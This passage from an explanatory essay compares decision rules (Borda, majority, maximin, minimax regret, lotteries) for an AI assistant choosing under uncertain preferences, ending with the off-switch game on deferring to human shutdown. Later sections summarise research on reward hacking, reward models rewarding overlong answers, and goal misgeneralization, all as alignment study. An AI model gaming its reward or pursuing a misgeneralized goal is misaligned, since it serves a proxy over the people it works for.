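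Both approaches choose conviction, although it comes last under two theories that together have 65 per cent of her credence. The retrial is almost as likely as conviction to be best and never comes lower than second, which someone who looks only at first places would miss. If each percentage point of credence counts as one vote, the Borda rule gives the retrial 134 points, acquittal 96 and conviction 70.

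### Why not a majority rule?

Majority rules also choose the retrial, because it beats each of the other options head to head. When no option beats all the others, these rules need another way to choose. The Simpson–Kramer method chooses the option whose largest defeat is smallest.

MacAskill and colleagues apply this to a manager who must choose between three job applicants. The manager has 30 per cent credence in a theory that ranks them ABC, 30 per cent in one that ranks them BCA and 40 per cent in one that ranks them CAB. These are the three repairs of the bare cycle, but with unequal weights. Each applicant loses one comparison, A and B by 70 to 30 and C by 60 to 40, so the manager hires C, whose loss is the smallest. The Borda rule also gives C the highest score, with 110 points to A's 100 and B's 90.

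Their objection to majority rules concerns changes of mind. For example, a military commander has four ways to get aid through enemy territory and divides her credence among five theories. She hears a good argument for the fifth theory and raises her credence in it from 1/16 to 1/4, keeping her credences in the other four in the same proportions to each other.

| Theory | Ranking, best to worst | Credence before | Credence after |
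|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| 2 | DABC | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| 3 | DACB | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| 4 | BCDA | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| 5 | CDBA | 1/16 | 5/20 |

The Simpson–Kramer method chooses D before the argument and B after it. But the fifth theory ranks D above B, so an argument for that theory has made the choice worse by that theory's ranking. MacAskill and colleagues think no acceptable rule can do this. The Borda rule chooses A before the argument and D after it, and the fifth theory ranks D above A.

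Other majority rules have the same problem. The economist Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every rule that always picks the option that beats all the others, when there is one, will sometimes fail in this way.

### The formula and the case for it

MacAskill and colleagues define an option's score as follows:

score(x) = Σ c(T) × (number of options T ranks below x − number of options T ranks above x)

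Here c(T) is the credence in theory T, and the sum covers all the theories. Subtracting the number of options above x can change the result only if some theory contains ties. Without the subtraction, a theory with ties would contribute fewer points in total. For example, a theory that ranks A above B and C, with B and C tied, would contribute two points instead of three. With the subtraction, each theory's points add up to zero.

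They later amend this by also giving each theory's scores the same variance, as in variance normalisation. Suppose one theory ranks A and B equal first and C and D equal last, and an equally probable theory ranks D first, then C, B and A. Under the original formula, B and D tie for first place. The amendment gives slightly more weight to the theory with ties, so B wins.

A theorem also supports this formula. A scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. According to MacAskill and colleagues, of the plausible rules that voting theorists commonly discuss, only scoring rules pass the commander's test. They add a condition called Cancellation, under which all the options tie if, in every pair, each option is equally likely to be the better one. H. P. Young proved that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that meets the corresponding condition for elections.

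*Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) gives another argument for the rule. It uses a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition, in which the result for two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. With four or more options, only the ordinary Borda rule meets this condition and the paper's other requirements. With three options, some very different rules meet the condition too.

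### What carries over to one person's preferences

For an assistant, the candidate rankings take the place of moral theories. They also lack a common unit, because the assistant can't infer the sizes of utilities from a preference cycle alone. In *Impartial Ordinalism*, Nehring (2023) treats moral uncertainty as one case of a broader problem, in which someone is unsure what her future preferences will be and knows only how she would rank her options under each possibility. He regards this as a question about rational choice, not ethics.

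The unequal weights carry over only if one candidate is the person's true ranking. In the earlier near-tie, where 300 choices slightly favoured ABC, the probabilities of ABC, CAB and BCA are about 61, 27 and 12 per cent. If each option earns one point for every option ranked below it, and the points are weighted by these probabilities, A scores 1.49, B 0.85 and C 0.66. The assistant therefore books A, for the same reason that the manager hires C.

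If there is no fact about which candidate is right, the candidates don't have probabilities. They all fit her choices equally well, so it is natural to weight them equally. There is then no favourite to follow, but the judge's example still gives us a reason to consider more than which option comes first under each candidate. Suppose S is worth 0.95 and comes second under all three candidates. S then has a Borda score of 6, while A, B and C have 4 each.

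The commander's test needs some adjustment because the candidates aren't guesses about anything, so the assistant can't become more confident in one. But it might discover a candidate it had overlooked. If the new candidate ranks D above B, adding it shouldn't switch the booking from D to B. So the objection to majority rules still applies.

Cancellation is the least secure step. Suppose two candidate rankings, ABC and CBA, have equal weight. Cancellation requires a three-way tie, but a cautious person might want B, which is never last. MacAskill and colleagues reply that we should by default be risk-neutral when we can average utilities, and so should be risk-neutral here too. That is reasonable if one of the rankings is true and the assistant is betting on which, but if neither is true, there is no bet, and I can't see why booking B as a compromise would be a mistake.

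### A tie in the four-option example

In the four-option example, each candidate gives 3 points to its best option, then 2, 1 and 0.

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A, B and C tie because each comes first once, second once and last once. Averaging selected A because it has a high utility in the ranking that places it second, but the Borda rule gives every second-placed option the same 2 points. MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule when theories come with meaningful utilities, so they wouldn't use it here if they trusted the utilities in the example.

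The rule does exclude S, the safe option, but this depends on the equal steps in points between places. A scoring rule that gave 10, 9, 8 and 0 points would treat last place as much worse than third. A, B and C would then score 19 each, and S would win with 24. This rule passes the commander's test but violates Cancellation. So whether the assistant may book S depends on Cancellation, the step in the argument that carries over least well.

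### Does the rule invent utilities?

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017) objects to the equal steps between ranks. Tarsney asks why third-from-last place should earn exactly twice as many points as second-from-last if a theory contains no information about the size of the differences between options. In an election, we might hope that voters' utilities are spaced roughly evenly, so that the points approximate them. But a theory that only ranks options has no underlying utilities to approximate. Tarsney adds that the treatment of ties also assumes information about sizes, since a bare ranking has no variance to equalise.

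*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) similarly describes the Borda count as a principled way to obtain utilities from a theory that only ranks options, and gives this as one reason to work only with theories that have utilities.

A defender could reply that we don't need to think of the points as utilities. We can count how many other options each option beats under each candidate ranking. This gives the same scores without assuming anything about how far apart the places in a ranking are. But it does assume that every comparison counts equally, which causes a different problem when someone divides up the options differently.

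For an assistant, the objection is more serious if the person has no true ranking. If they have one, they probably like some options much more than others, and even spacing is a rough guess at how much. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Borda rule in effect values a second-placed option at 0.67, which is close to B's 0.7 under u1 but well below A's 0.9 under u3.

Tarsney proposes an alternative, a majority rule called the uncovered set. Roughly, it drops option X if some option Y beats both X and everything X beats. In the four-option example, this removes S and leaves A, B and C. The Borda rule gives the same shortlist, but the uncovered set doesn't depend on any spacing.

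### When only some candidates have utilities

An assistant may know the sizes of utilities under some candidates but only the order of the options under others. It could first average the candidates with comparable utilities, then use the Borda rule to combine the resulting ranking with the others. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can go wrong.

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
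| 1 | 4/9 | first | second | third |
| 2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Theories 2 and 3 together favour C, and their combined weight of 5/9 exceeds theory 1's 4/9, so C wins. If we rule out theory 2, A wins even though theory 2 ranks A first, because theory 1 now has a weight of 4/7 against 3/7 for theory 3.

MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively prefer a single step: rescaling the Borda scores to the same variance as the utilities and averaging everything together. They stress that the rescaled scores are only a device for reaching a decision. Tarsney, in *Vive la Différence?*, tentatively defends working in stages as the least bad approach. He points out that theories can differ in many other ways. For instance, some only sort actions into permissible and impermissible, and others allow infinite values.

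### How many options is one hotel?

If the points depend on how many options there are, someone has to decide what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case in which a woman can flick a switch to divert a runaway train from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Under the Borda rule, she should flick it. But if she can flick it left or right, and we count these as two options, she should do nothing under the same rule.

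The same thing can happen with hotels. Suppose a website lists two identical rooms at A separately, so the four-option example has five options. With the formula that subtracts the options above, C scores 2, each room at A scores 1, B scores 0 and S scores −4. This breaks the three-way tie, and the assistant books C, which benefits because two of the three candidate rankings place it above both rooms at A.

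MacAskill and colleagues respond by using a measure, which gives each option a size. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill explains that "drinking tea tomorrow" takes up more of the space of possibilities than "drinking tea with my left hand tomorrow at 3pm". An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If each hotel has a size of 1/4, the two rooms at A have 1/8 each, and A, B and C tie again with a score of 1/4.

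But we need some way to choose the sizes. Tarsney doubts that any natural measure would keep the result from depending on irrelevant facts. For example, we might measure hotels by their number of rooms. If B has 200 rooms and A, C and S have 100 each, B's size is 0.4 and each of the others has size 0.2. A then scores 0.4, B 0.2 and C 0, so the assistant books A. A wins because it beats B and B is large, although B's size is no reason to stay at A.

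Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also criticises the ordinary Borda rule for depending too much on near-identical and clearly inferior options. He proposes letting the preferences determine how much each comparison counts. An assistant could, for example, weight each option by the share of candidates that rank it first. A, B and C would each get a third and S would get nothing, however many rooms they had, so the tie would remain.

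The rule also requires deciding which options to include. MacAskill and colleagues lean towards counting only those available in the current decision, because nobody can work out how much of the space of all conceivable options ranks above or below a given one. The drawback is that removing a losing option can change the winner.

### Rankings with gaps

The Borda rule also has trouble with theories that leave some options unranked against each other. The philosopher Lee Elkin argues that an extended version of the rule designed for such theories fails.

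In Ruth Chang's dessert example, someone prefers apple pie with cream to plain apple pie, but ranks neither against lemon sorbet. The Borda rule scores each dessert by counting the options below it and subtracting those above it, so the pie with cream scores 1, the sorbet 0 and the plain pie −1. This places the sorbet between the two pies, although the person has expressed no such preference.

Using only complete rankings as candidates doesn't avoid this. The sorbet can go above both pies, between them or below both, which gives three complete rankings. If we add up the Borda scores over these rankings, the pie with cream gets 5, the sorbet 3 and the plain pie 1, so the sorbet ends up in the middle again. As with Armstrong's method, an option she has never compared with anything comes out as average.

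Elkin proposes approval voting instead. In its basic form, we sort the options into acceptable and unacceptable under each theory, then choose the option that is acceptable under the theories with the most total credence. This doesn't require ranking every pair, so we could call both the pie with cream and the sorbet acceptable without comparing them.

However, the method needs a standard for what is acceptable. In the four-option example, we might accept any option whose utility reaches a cutoff.

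| Cutoff | A | B | C | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | S |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A and B |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A, B and C |

The numbers in the table are the candidates under which each option is acceptable. A person can often say which hotels she would be content with, even when she can't rank them, so this may be easier to learn than a full set of utilities. But if the assistant has to guess the cutoff for an acceptable hotel, it is in effect choosing the hotel for her.

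### AI systems that weigh moral theories

Researchers have also applied ideas about moral uncertainty directly to AI. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models that follow different ethical theories, and discusses averaging the theories' values by credence. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats theories as members of a society and weights them by credence. Fanaticism occurs when an improbable theory dominates an average because it assigns enormous values. The Borda rule avoids this, because multiplying every utility in u2 by 100 does not change the Borda scores.

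*Accounting for Context* (2026) studies a more recent proposal, in which a system adjusts its credences in moral theories, and so the theories' weights, to the context. It proves that a class of such systems will sometimes rank one action above another when every theory ranks them the other way. This can happen if the weights differ between actions. Suppose one theory assigns two actions values of 10 and 11, and another assigns them 1 and 2. A system that relies on the first theory for the first action and the second theory for the second action will compare 10 with 2 and choose the first action, which both theories rate lower.

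An assistant could make the same mistake by relying on one candidate ranking for hotels near the station and another for hotels by the sea. With fixed weights, the Borda rule never reverses a preference that all the candidate rankings share.

### Reward models that already count this way

Developers may be using the Borda rule without having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when a Bradley–Terry model learns from choices that depend on something it can't observe, which they call hidden context. This may be who is answering, the day of the week or a passing error of judgement. One example is the adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she had just taught.

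Here, an option's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over another option. If the data cover all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any score, the model ranks the options by Borda count.

Apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts as many wins for each option as the option actually had. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also had more actual wins. In the near-tie with 300 choices, the person chose A most often and B and C equally often, so the model would rank A first, with B and C tied behind it.

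Suppose someone's choices follow each of the three candidates in the four-option example a third of the time. A, B and C would each win five ninths of their comparisons, and S would win a third. The trained model would rate A, B and C equally, although A has the highest average utility. This result could change if the data covered some pairs more often than others, for example if one of the three questions in the cycle came up twice.

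Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and slightly prefer answers that leave out information about grants for poorer students. A few users need that information badly. The comparisons record which answer each user preferred but not how much it mattered to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the information out.

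They also show that the model usually ranks options by average utility if the hidden context affects all of them in the same random way. In other cases it may not, even if a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pair. Another of their results bears on Tarsney's objection. Taking the Borda count is the same as replacing each utility with its percentile among all the options in that context and then averaging. So reward training of this kind puts a definite scale on bare comparisons, whether or not the developer intended one.

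Later research has narrowed the theorem's scope. The work on features and unanimous preferences showed that when a model calculates scores from an option's features, it may differ from the Borda rule and can do worse.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but they did not tell the model which was which. They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 per cent of cases. One version of the new model did so in 32 per cent of cases when they compared average scores, but in only 13 per cent when they compared the bottom 1 per cent of each answer's range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was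 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model. Detecting the disagreement therefore helped only when the researchers also used a more cautious rule for choosing between answers.

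## Choosing for the worst case

Siththaranjan and colleagues' model did best against harmful answers when they judged each answer by the bottom of its range of scores. An assistant can likewise judge each option by its worst case across the candidate rankings. Under maximin, it chooses the option whose lowest value under any candidate is highest. Under minimax regret, it calculates how far each option falls short of the best option under each candidate, then chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

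| Option | Lowest value | Shortfall under u1 | Under u2 | Under u3 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| S | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under both rules, the system books S, which almost every other rule excluded. The two rules must agree here because the best option has a utility of 1 under every candidate, so each option's shortfall is 1 minus its utility.

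Maximin and minimax regret can select different options when some candidate gives every available option a low score. Suppose the scale covers every hotel in the city, but only X and Y have rooms tonight. One candidate gives X 0.9 and Y 0.3, and another gives X 0.1 and Y 0.2. Maximin selects Y, because Y's lowest score is 0.2 and X's is 0.1. Minimax regret selects X, because X falls short of the better hotel by at most 0.1, while Y could fall short by 0.6. Minimax regret looks more sensible here, because if the second candidate is right, the person will have a poor night in either hotel.

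### The case for a guaranteed floor

Averaging needs weights, and the assistant may have no good grounds for choosing them, since even equal weights depend on how we describe the candidate rankings. The minimum of 0.4 holds whatever the weights are. The assistant is also risking someone else's evening, which is a reason to be more careful than she might be.

There is formal support for this in Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*. They consider someone who has to choose between bets without knowing the exact probabilities. She has one utility function and a set of probabilities that the evidence allows. She can convince others that one bet is at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. This ranking has gaps, and she still has to decide. Two conditions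 connect the ranking she can defend to the choices she makes:

- Consistency: if she can show that one bet is at least as good as another, she treats it as at least as good.
- Caution: if she can't show that a bet is at least as good as some sure outcome, she treats the sure outcome as at least as good as the bet.

Suppose a bet has an expected utility of between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the probabilities. The bet is better than a sure outcome worth 0.29 under every probability, so by Consistency she must rank the bet at least as high. The bet is worse than a sure outcome worth 0.31 under some probability, so by Caution she must rank the sure outcome at least as high. The same argument works for sure outcomes as close to 0.3 as we like, so she must value the bet at 0.3, its lowest expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard background conditions, Consistency and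 Caution both hold exactly when she follows maximin over the same set of probabilities.

To apply the theorem to an assistant, we can treat each option as a bet on which candidate is right. A scores 1, 0 or 0.9, depending on which candidate is right, and S scores 0.4 in every case. If we allow every weighting of the candidates, an option's average is lowest when all the weight is on the candidate that gives it the lowest score, so ranking options by their lowest average is the same as maximin.

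But S is a sure outcome only if 0.4 means the same under all three candidates. If we double the numbers in u2, S is worth 0.4, 0.8 or 0.4, depending on the candidate, and no option on the list is sure. In the original theorem, the person can rank all sure outcomes and is unsure only about the facts. Here the candidates differ on the outcomes themselves, so the theorem applies only after someone has chosen a common scale.

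The case for maximin also depends mostly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call "a much more demanding assumption" than Consistency. A person could fill the same gaps recklessly, so the need to fill them doesn't commit anyone to maximin. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) studies people who can't fully evaluate complicated bets but can put bounds on their value. Cautious people value such a bet at its lower bound, and reckless people value it at its upper bound. A reckless assistant would value A, B and C at 1 each and never book S.

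Gilboa and colleagues accept that many people find the rule too extreme, and mention milder versions that use only some of the probabilities consistent with the evidence. For example, the assistant could consider only weightings that give every candidate ranking at least a quarter of the weight. The lowest averages are then 0.475 for A, 0.425 for B, 0.4 for S and 0.375 for C, so the assistant books A. It switches from S to A when the minimum weight reaches about 21 per cent. When the minimum is a third, the weights must be equal, so the rule is the same as averaging.

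### Valuing a lottery by its certainty equivalent

For lotteries over money, an AI system can be cautious without choosing a common scale by using certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person likes exactly as much as the lottery. Suppose a lottery pays £100 or nothing with equal chances. If a candidate's utility is just the amount of money, the certainty equivalent is £50. If it is the square root of the amount, the expected utility is 5 and the certainty equivalent is £25. Doubling a candidate's utilities doesn't change the certainty equivalent, because it doubles the utility of both the lottery and every sure sum.

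Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, value a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent:

V(p) = inf c(p, v), where c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v])

Here p is the lottery, v ranges over the set of utility functions, and inf means the lowest value (or the lower limit, if the values approach it without reaching it). In the example, the lottery is worth £25, so a cautious person would rather have £30 for sure.

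They also prove a counterpart to the theorem about bets. Suppose someone's preferences over money lotteries have gaps but otherwise satisfy the usual axioms, and more money is always better. If she fills the gaps by choosing the sure sum whenever she can't rank it against a lottery, there is only one way to complete her preferences. In the completed ranking, each lottery is worth its lowest certainty equivalent across the set of utility functions that represents her original preferences.

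This model can explain some choices that look like mistakes. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, more than half of 95 people preferred $3,000 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with the chances of winning divided by four, so nobody who maximises the expected value of a single utility function can have both preferences. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that two utility functions are enough to produce both. In their example, the 80 per cent chance is worth about $2,904, less than the sure $3,000. In the second pair, the chance of $4,000 is worth about $535 and the chance of $3,000 about $530. An assistant that looked for the single utility function that best fit the person's choices would treat part of this pattern as an error, although the person may just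 be cautious.

The method doesn't help with the cycle. It works because all the utility functions in the set rank sure sums the same way and differ only in the attitude to risk they represent. A sure £30 is worth £30 under all of them. The candidate rankings in the four-option example order A, B and C differently even when there is no risk.

The assistant could try to put a price on each option, such as the discount on S that would make S as good as A. But it would need to know how much money matters under each candidate, which it can't learn from the cycle. Prices also give more influence to candidates under which money matters little, because even a mild dislike of A then translates into a large sum. Such a candidate will often determine the worst case.

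Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one by Fabio Maccheroni, which takes the lowest expected utility instead of the lowest certainty equivalent. Maccheroni's model allows several valuations of a sure outcome, so it is closer to maximin over candidates, but it again needs a common scale. One of its axioms also refers to a best possible outcome, but u1, u2 and u3 each rank a different outcome highest.

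### A lottery that beats the safe option

S has the highest worst-case utility of the four options, but a lottery can do better. An equal lottery over A, B and C has an expected utility of at least 0.5 under every candidate, compared with 0.4 for S. The best lottery gives A a probability of about 28 per cent, B 41 per cent and C 31 per cent, and has an expected utility of about 0.56 under all three candidates.

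No lottery can guarantee more. If we weight u1, u2 and u3 by about 24, 40 and 36 per cent, then A, B and C each average 0.56 and S averages 0.4. Every lottery therefore averages at most 0.56 with these weights, so none can exceed 0.56 under all three candidates. Minimax regret also selects this lottery, with an expected shortfall of 0.44 instead of 0.6. If the assistant may randomise, it should therefore book S outright only if S is worth more than about 0.56.

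The theories that support maximin also support randomising. Gilboa and colleagues describe two bets, one that pays 1 if some event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and another that pays the reverse. Each bet is worth 0 in the worst case, but an equal mixture of the two is worth a half whether or not the event happens. Anyone who argues for S from their theorem needs a separate reason to rule out the lottery.

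One reason is that, as noted earlier, the person ends up with A, B or C, not with an average. Her chance of getting the option worth 0 is 31 per cent under u1, 28 per cent under u2 and 41 per cent under u3.

Whether this matters depends on what the numbers mean. If u1, u2 and u3 are utility functions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, each already includes her attitude to risk, and she would prefer the lottery to S whichever one is hers. An assistant that refused the lottery would then be more cautious than she is. But if the numbers are only ratings of how much she would enjoy each hotel, a higher average rating doesn't show that she would accept the risk.

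It also matters whether one of the candidates is her true ranking. If one is, the draw doesn't affect which one it is, and the lottery protects her against the uncertainty. If there is no true ranking among them, then whatever the lottery picks will be the worst option under a ranking that fits her preferences equally well. S is the only booking that avoids this, so the case for it is strongest when no candidate is her true ranking.

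Randomising also has practical problems. A person who asks why she is staying at B may not be satisfied to hear that the assistant picked it at random, although the assistant could tell her about the draw beforehand. The assistant also has to stick to the result, because if it draws A and then compares A with S again using maximin, it will switch to S.

An assistant that books repeatedly has less need to choose at random, because it can divide the bookings among the options. Over ten weekends, three stays at A, four at B and three at C would average at least 0.55 under every candidate, if the value of one stay doesn't depend on the others. For a serious one-time decision, such as a choice of surgery, few people would want their assistant to draw lots without asking.

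### How much is a floor worth?

Critics of worst-case rules object that these rules give up too much to improve the worst case slightly. If S were worth only 0.01 under every candidate, a system using maximin would still book it instead of A, which is worth 1 and 0.9 under two of the three. Minimax regret would lead to the same choice, because S's largest shortfall would be 0.99 and A's would be 1.

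Allowing lotteries answers this version of the objection. Without lotteries, a defender of the rule can say that some outcomes are bad enough to justify almost any sacrifice. That is true of a missed operation but not of a dull hotel. Range normalisation gives both a utility of 0, so the rule treats them the same. The assistant needs to know how bad the worst outcome would be before deciding whether to use the rule.

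A single unusual candidate ranking can also decide the result. Suppose X scores 1 and Y scores 0.4 under 99 candidates, while X scores 0.3 and Y scores 0.4 under one other. A system using maximin would book Y, because Y's lowest score is higher. Using minimax regret, it would book X, whose largest shortfall is 0.1, compared with 0.6 for Y. But if X scored 0 and Y scored 0.7 under the last candidate, X's largest shortfall would be 0.7 and Y's would still be 0.6, so the system would book Y under minimax regret too.

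When one candidate ranking differs from 99 others, the number of candidates on each side may mean very little, because the 99 may be slight variations on one another and the unusual one fits the person's choices just as well. A compromise is to ignore the worst few per cent of cases, as in a percentile rule that Erick Delage and Shie Mannor developed for uncertain rewards. But the assistant then needs to know how probable the candidates are, and if it knew that, it would have less reason to prefer a worst-case rule to an average.

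### What counts as doing nothing?

The examples so far assume that the person has no booking yet. If she already has one, the assistant might judge each change by what she would gain or lose. Suppose she has booked A. Switching to S would lose her 0.6 under u1, switching to B would lose her 0.9 under u3, and switching to C would lose her 1 under u1. Keeping A loses her nothing, so an assistant using maximin over gains and losses would keep it. If she had booked B, C or S, the assistant would keep that booking instead. In general, an assistant using this version of the rule never gives up the current booking unless some alternative is at least as good under every candidate.

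*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) attributes the endowment effect, in which people ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, to caution combined with uncertainty about which utility function to use. Suppose a sea view is worth £10 a night to a hotel guest under one candidate utility function and £40 under another. A cautious assistant acting for her would pay at most £10 to get the view and ask for at least £40 to give it up. At a price of £25, it would leave her in whichever room she started with.

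*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter rule, under which a new option replaces the current one only if its worst case is better than the current option's best case. In the four-option example, this rule also keeps whichever of the four is already booked. It would replace S with the best lottery, whose expected value is 0.56 under every candidate, but it would not replace A, whose best case is 1.

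Keeping the current booking makes sense if the person chose it herself, since her choice is evidence that she wants it, but much less sense if a website selected the room by default. Minimax regret doesn't depend on which option we treat as the starting point, because it compares options only with each other under the same candidate. Adding a constant to a candidate's utilities doesn't change any shortfall, but stretching the candidate's scale does, and this can affect which option is chosen.

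### Worst-case rules in reward learning

AI researchers have a practical reason to consider the worst case. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for training. Training pushes a system towards the answers with the highest scores, including some that score highly only because the model overestimates them. Small errors can therefore have large effects, such as long or repetitive answers that the model rates highly but people don't.

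*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) presents an early worst-case method. It applies to a system that takes a series of actions and knows only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. For each policy (a rule for choosing actions), the method calculates the largest amount by which another policy could beat it under any reward function within the bounds. It then chooses the policy for which this amount is smallest.

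They also used regret to decide which rewards to ask the user about. In 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. About two thirds of the original uncertainty about rewards remained, because most of that uncertainty did not affect the decision. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, the method required questions about only 12 per cent of the 900 possible rewards, while the corresponding maximin method required questions about 68 per cent and found worse policies. After the first few questions, the regret method's policies had higher worst-case values than maximin's, because its questions were more useful.

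*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies minimax regret to goals that fit the training data equally well. In it, a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese is almost always in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to nearly the same behaviour. The worst case here is the maze where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result, rather than the worst candidate. An adversary looks for such mazes, which tend to have the cheese away from that corner.

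Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if mazes with the cheese away from the corner are rare enough, a policy can be almost optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal. A policy that comes close to minimising the largest regret can't pursue the wrong goal in this way. In the experiments, ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The regret-based methods all produced mice that went to the cheese when only 1 per cent did. These methods were less reliable in a harder task with keys and chests, where one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

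The paper also shows that maximin can fail when even the best policy does badly in some mazes. An adversary that looks for low scores can choose a maze with no route to the cheese, where every policy scores 0 and the mouse learns nothing. Regret is also 0 there, so a regret-based adversary does not favor that maze. But the regret-based method relies on a correct reward signal in the unusual mazes. An assistant that has only a person's cyclic preferences lacks such a signal, because it cannot determine which candidate ranking is right when they disagree.

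Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) apply maximin to the rewards themselves in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They start with an imperfect reward and a reference policy. They consider every reward function that has a given correlation with the imperfect one in the situations the reference policy encounters, and train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They compare this method with ORPO, an earlier method that uses only the imperfect reward and penalises departures from the reference policy.

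| Test | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model answers | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The maximin policy has a better worst case in every test, but a lower true reward in three of the five. The differences in true reward come partly from the maximin rule and partly from Liu and colleagues measuring departures from the reference policy more thoroughly than the original ORPO did. When they used the same measurement with ORPO in the first four tests, its true rewards were 10.3, 1.2, 6,300 and 4.0, so the maximin policy's true reward was at least as high in all four.

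The worst-case scores in the table are less impressive than they look, because they are all negative and Liu and colleagues set the scale so that the reference policy scores 0 under every reward function in the set. Keeping the reference policy would therefore have given a better guarantee. The best achievable worst-case score can't be below 0, so training fell short of it.

Cautious policies give up less true reward when they are trained against fewer reward functions. In the traffic and pandemic tests, Liu and colleagues also trained policies against only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The true reward rose to 16.5 in the traffic test and 3.7 in the pandemic test, and the worst cases within this smaller set were slightly above 0. The worst cases fell slightly below 0 when the set was built from the features of the true reward, some of which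 were missing from training.

Situations that the reference policy never encounters are harder to deal with because the data don't constrain their reward. That reward could be arbitrarily low, so a policy that enters these situations has no lower bound on its reward. Liu and colleagues exclude these situations from the reported worst cases. A maximin assistant with equally little information about a new hotel could never book it, however much the person might like it.

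## Asking the human

The rules so far all have the assistant settle the tie by itself, although it could usually ask the person. If one of the candidates is her true ranking, she probably knows more about which one it is than the assistant can infer from a few bookings. If none of them is, someone still has to choose between A, B and C, and it should be her because it is her trip.

The first reason, which most of the formal work addresses, treats her answer as evidence, so an assistant with better evidence could do without it. The second applies even to an assistant that always guesses right, because it treats her answer as a decision. Someone may object when a friend accepts a job on her behalf, even if he correctly predicted that she would take it.

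### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot built to serve a person would have a reason to let her switch it off. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for her decision. Doing nothing is worth 0 to her, and the action is worth U, which she knows but the robot doesn't.

If she is rational, she approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring therefore yields U or 0, whichever is higher, and its expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never lower than U and never lower than 0, it follows that

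E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without her. Deferring avoids the losses from bad actions compared with acting at once, and keeps the gains from good ones compared with doing nothing. The robot's incentive to defer is the smaller of these two amounts. This incentive is positive whenever the action could be either good or bad, even if the robot is almost sure the action is good.

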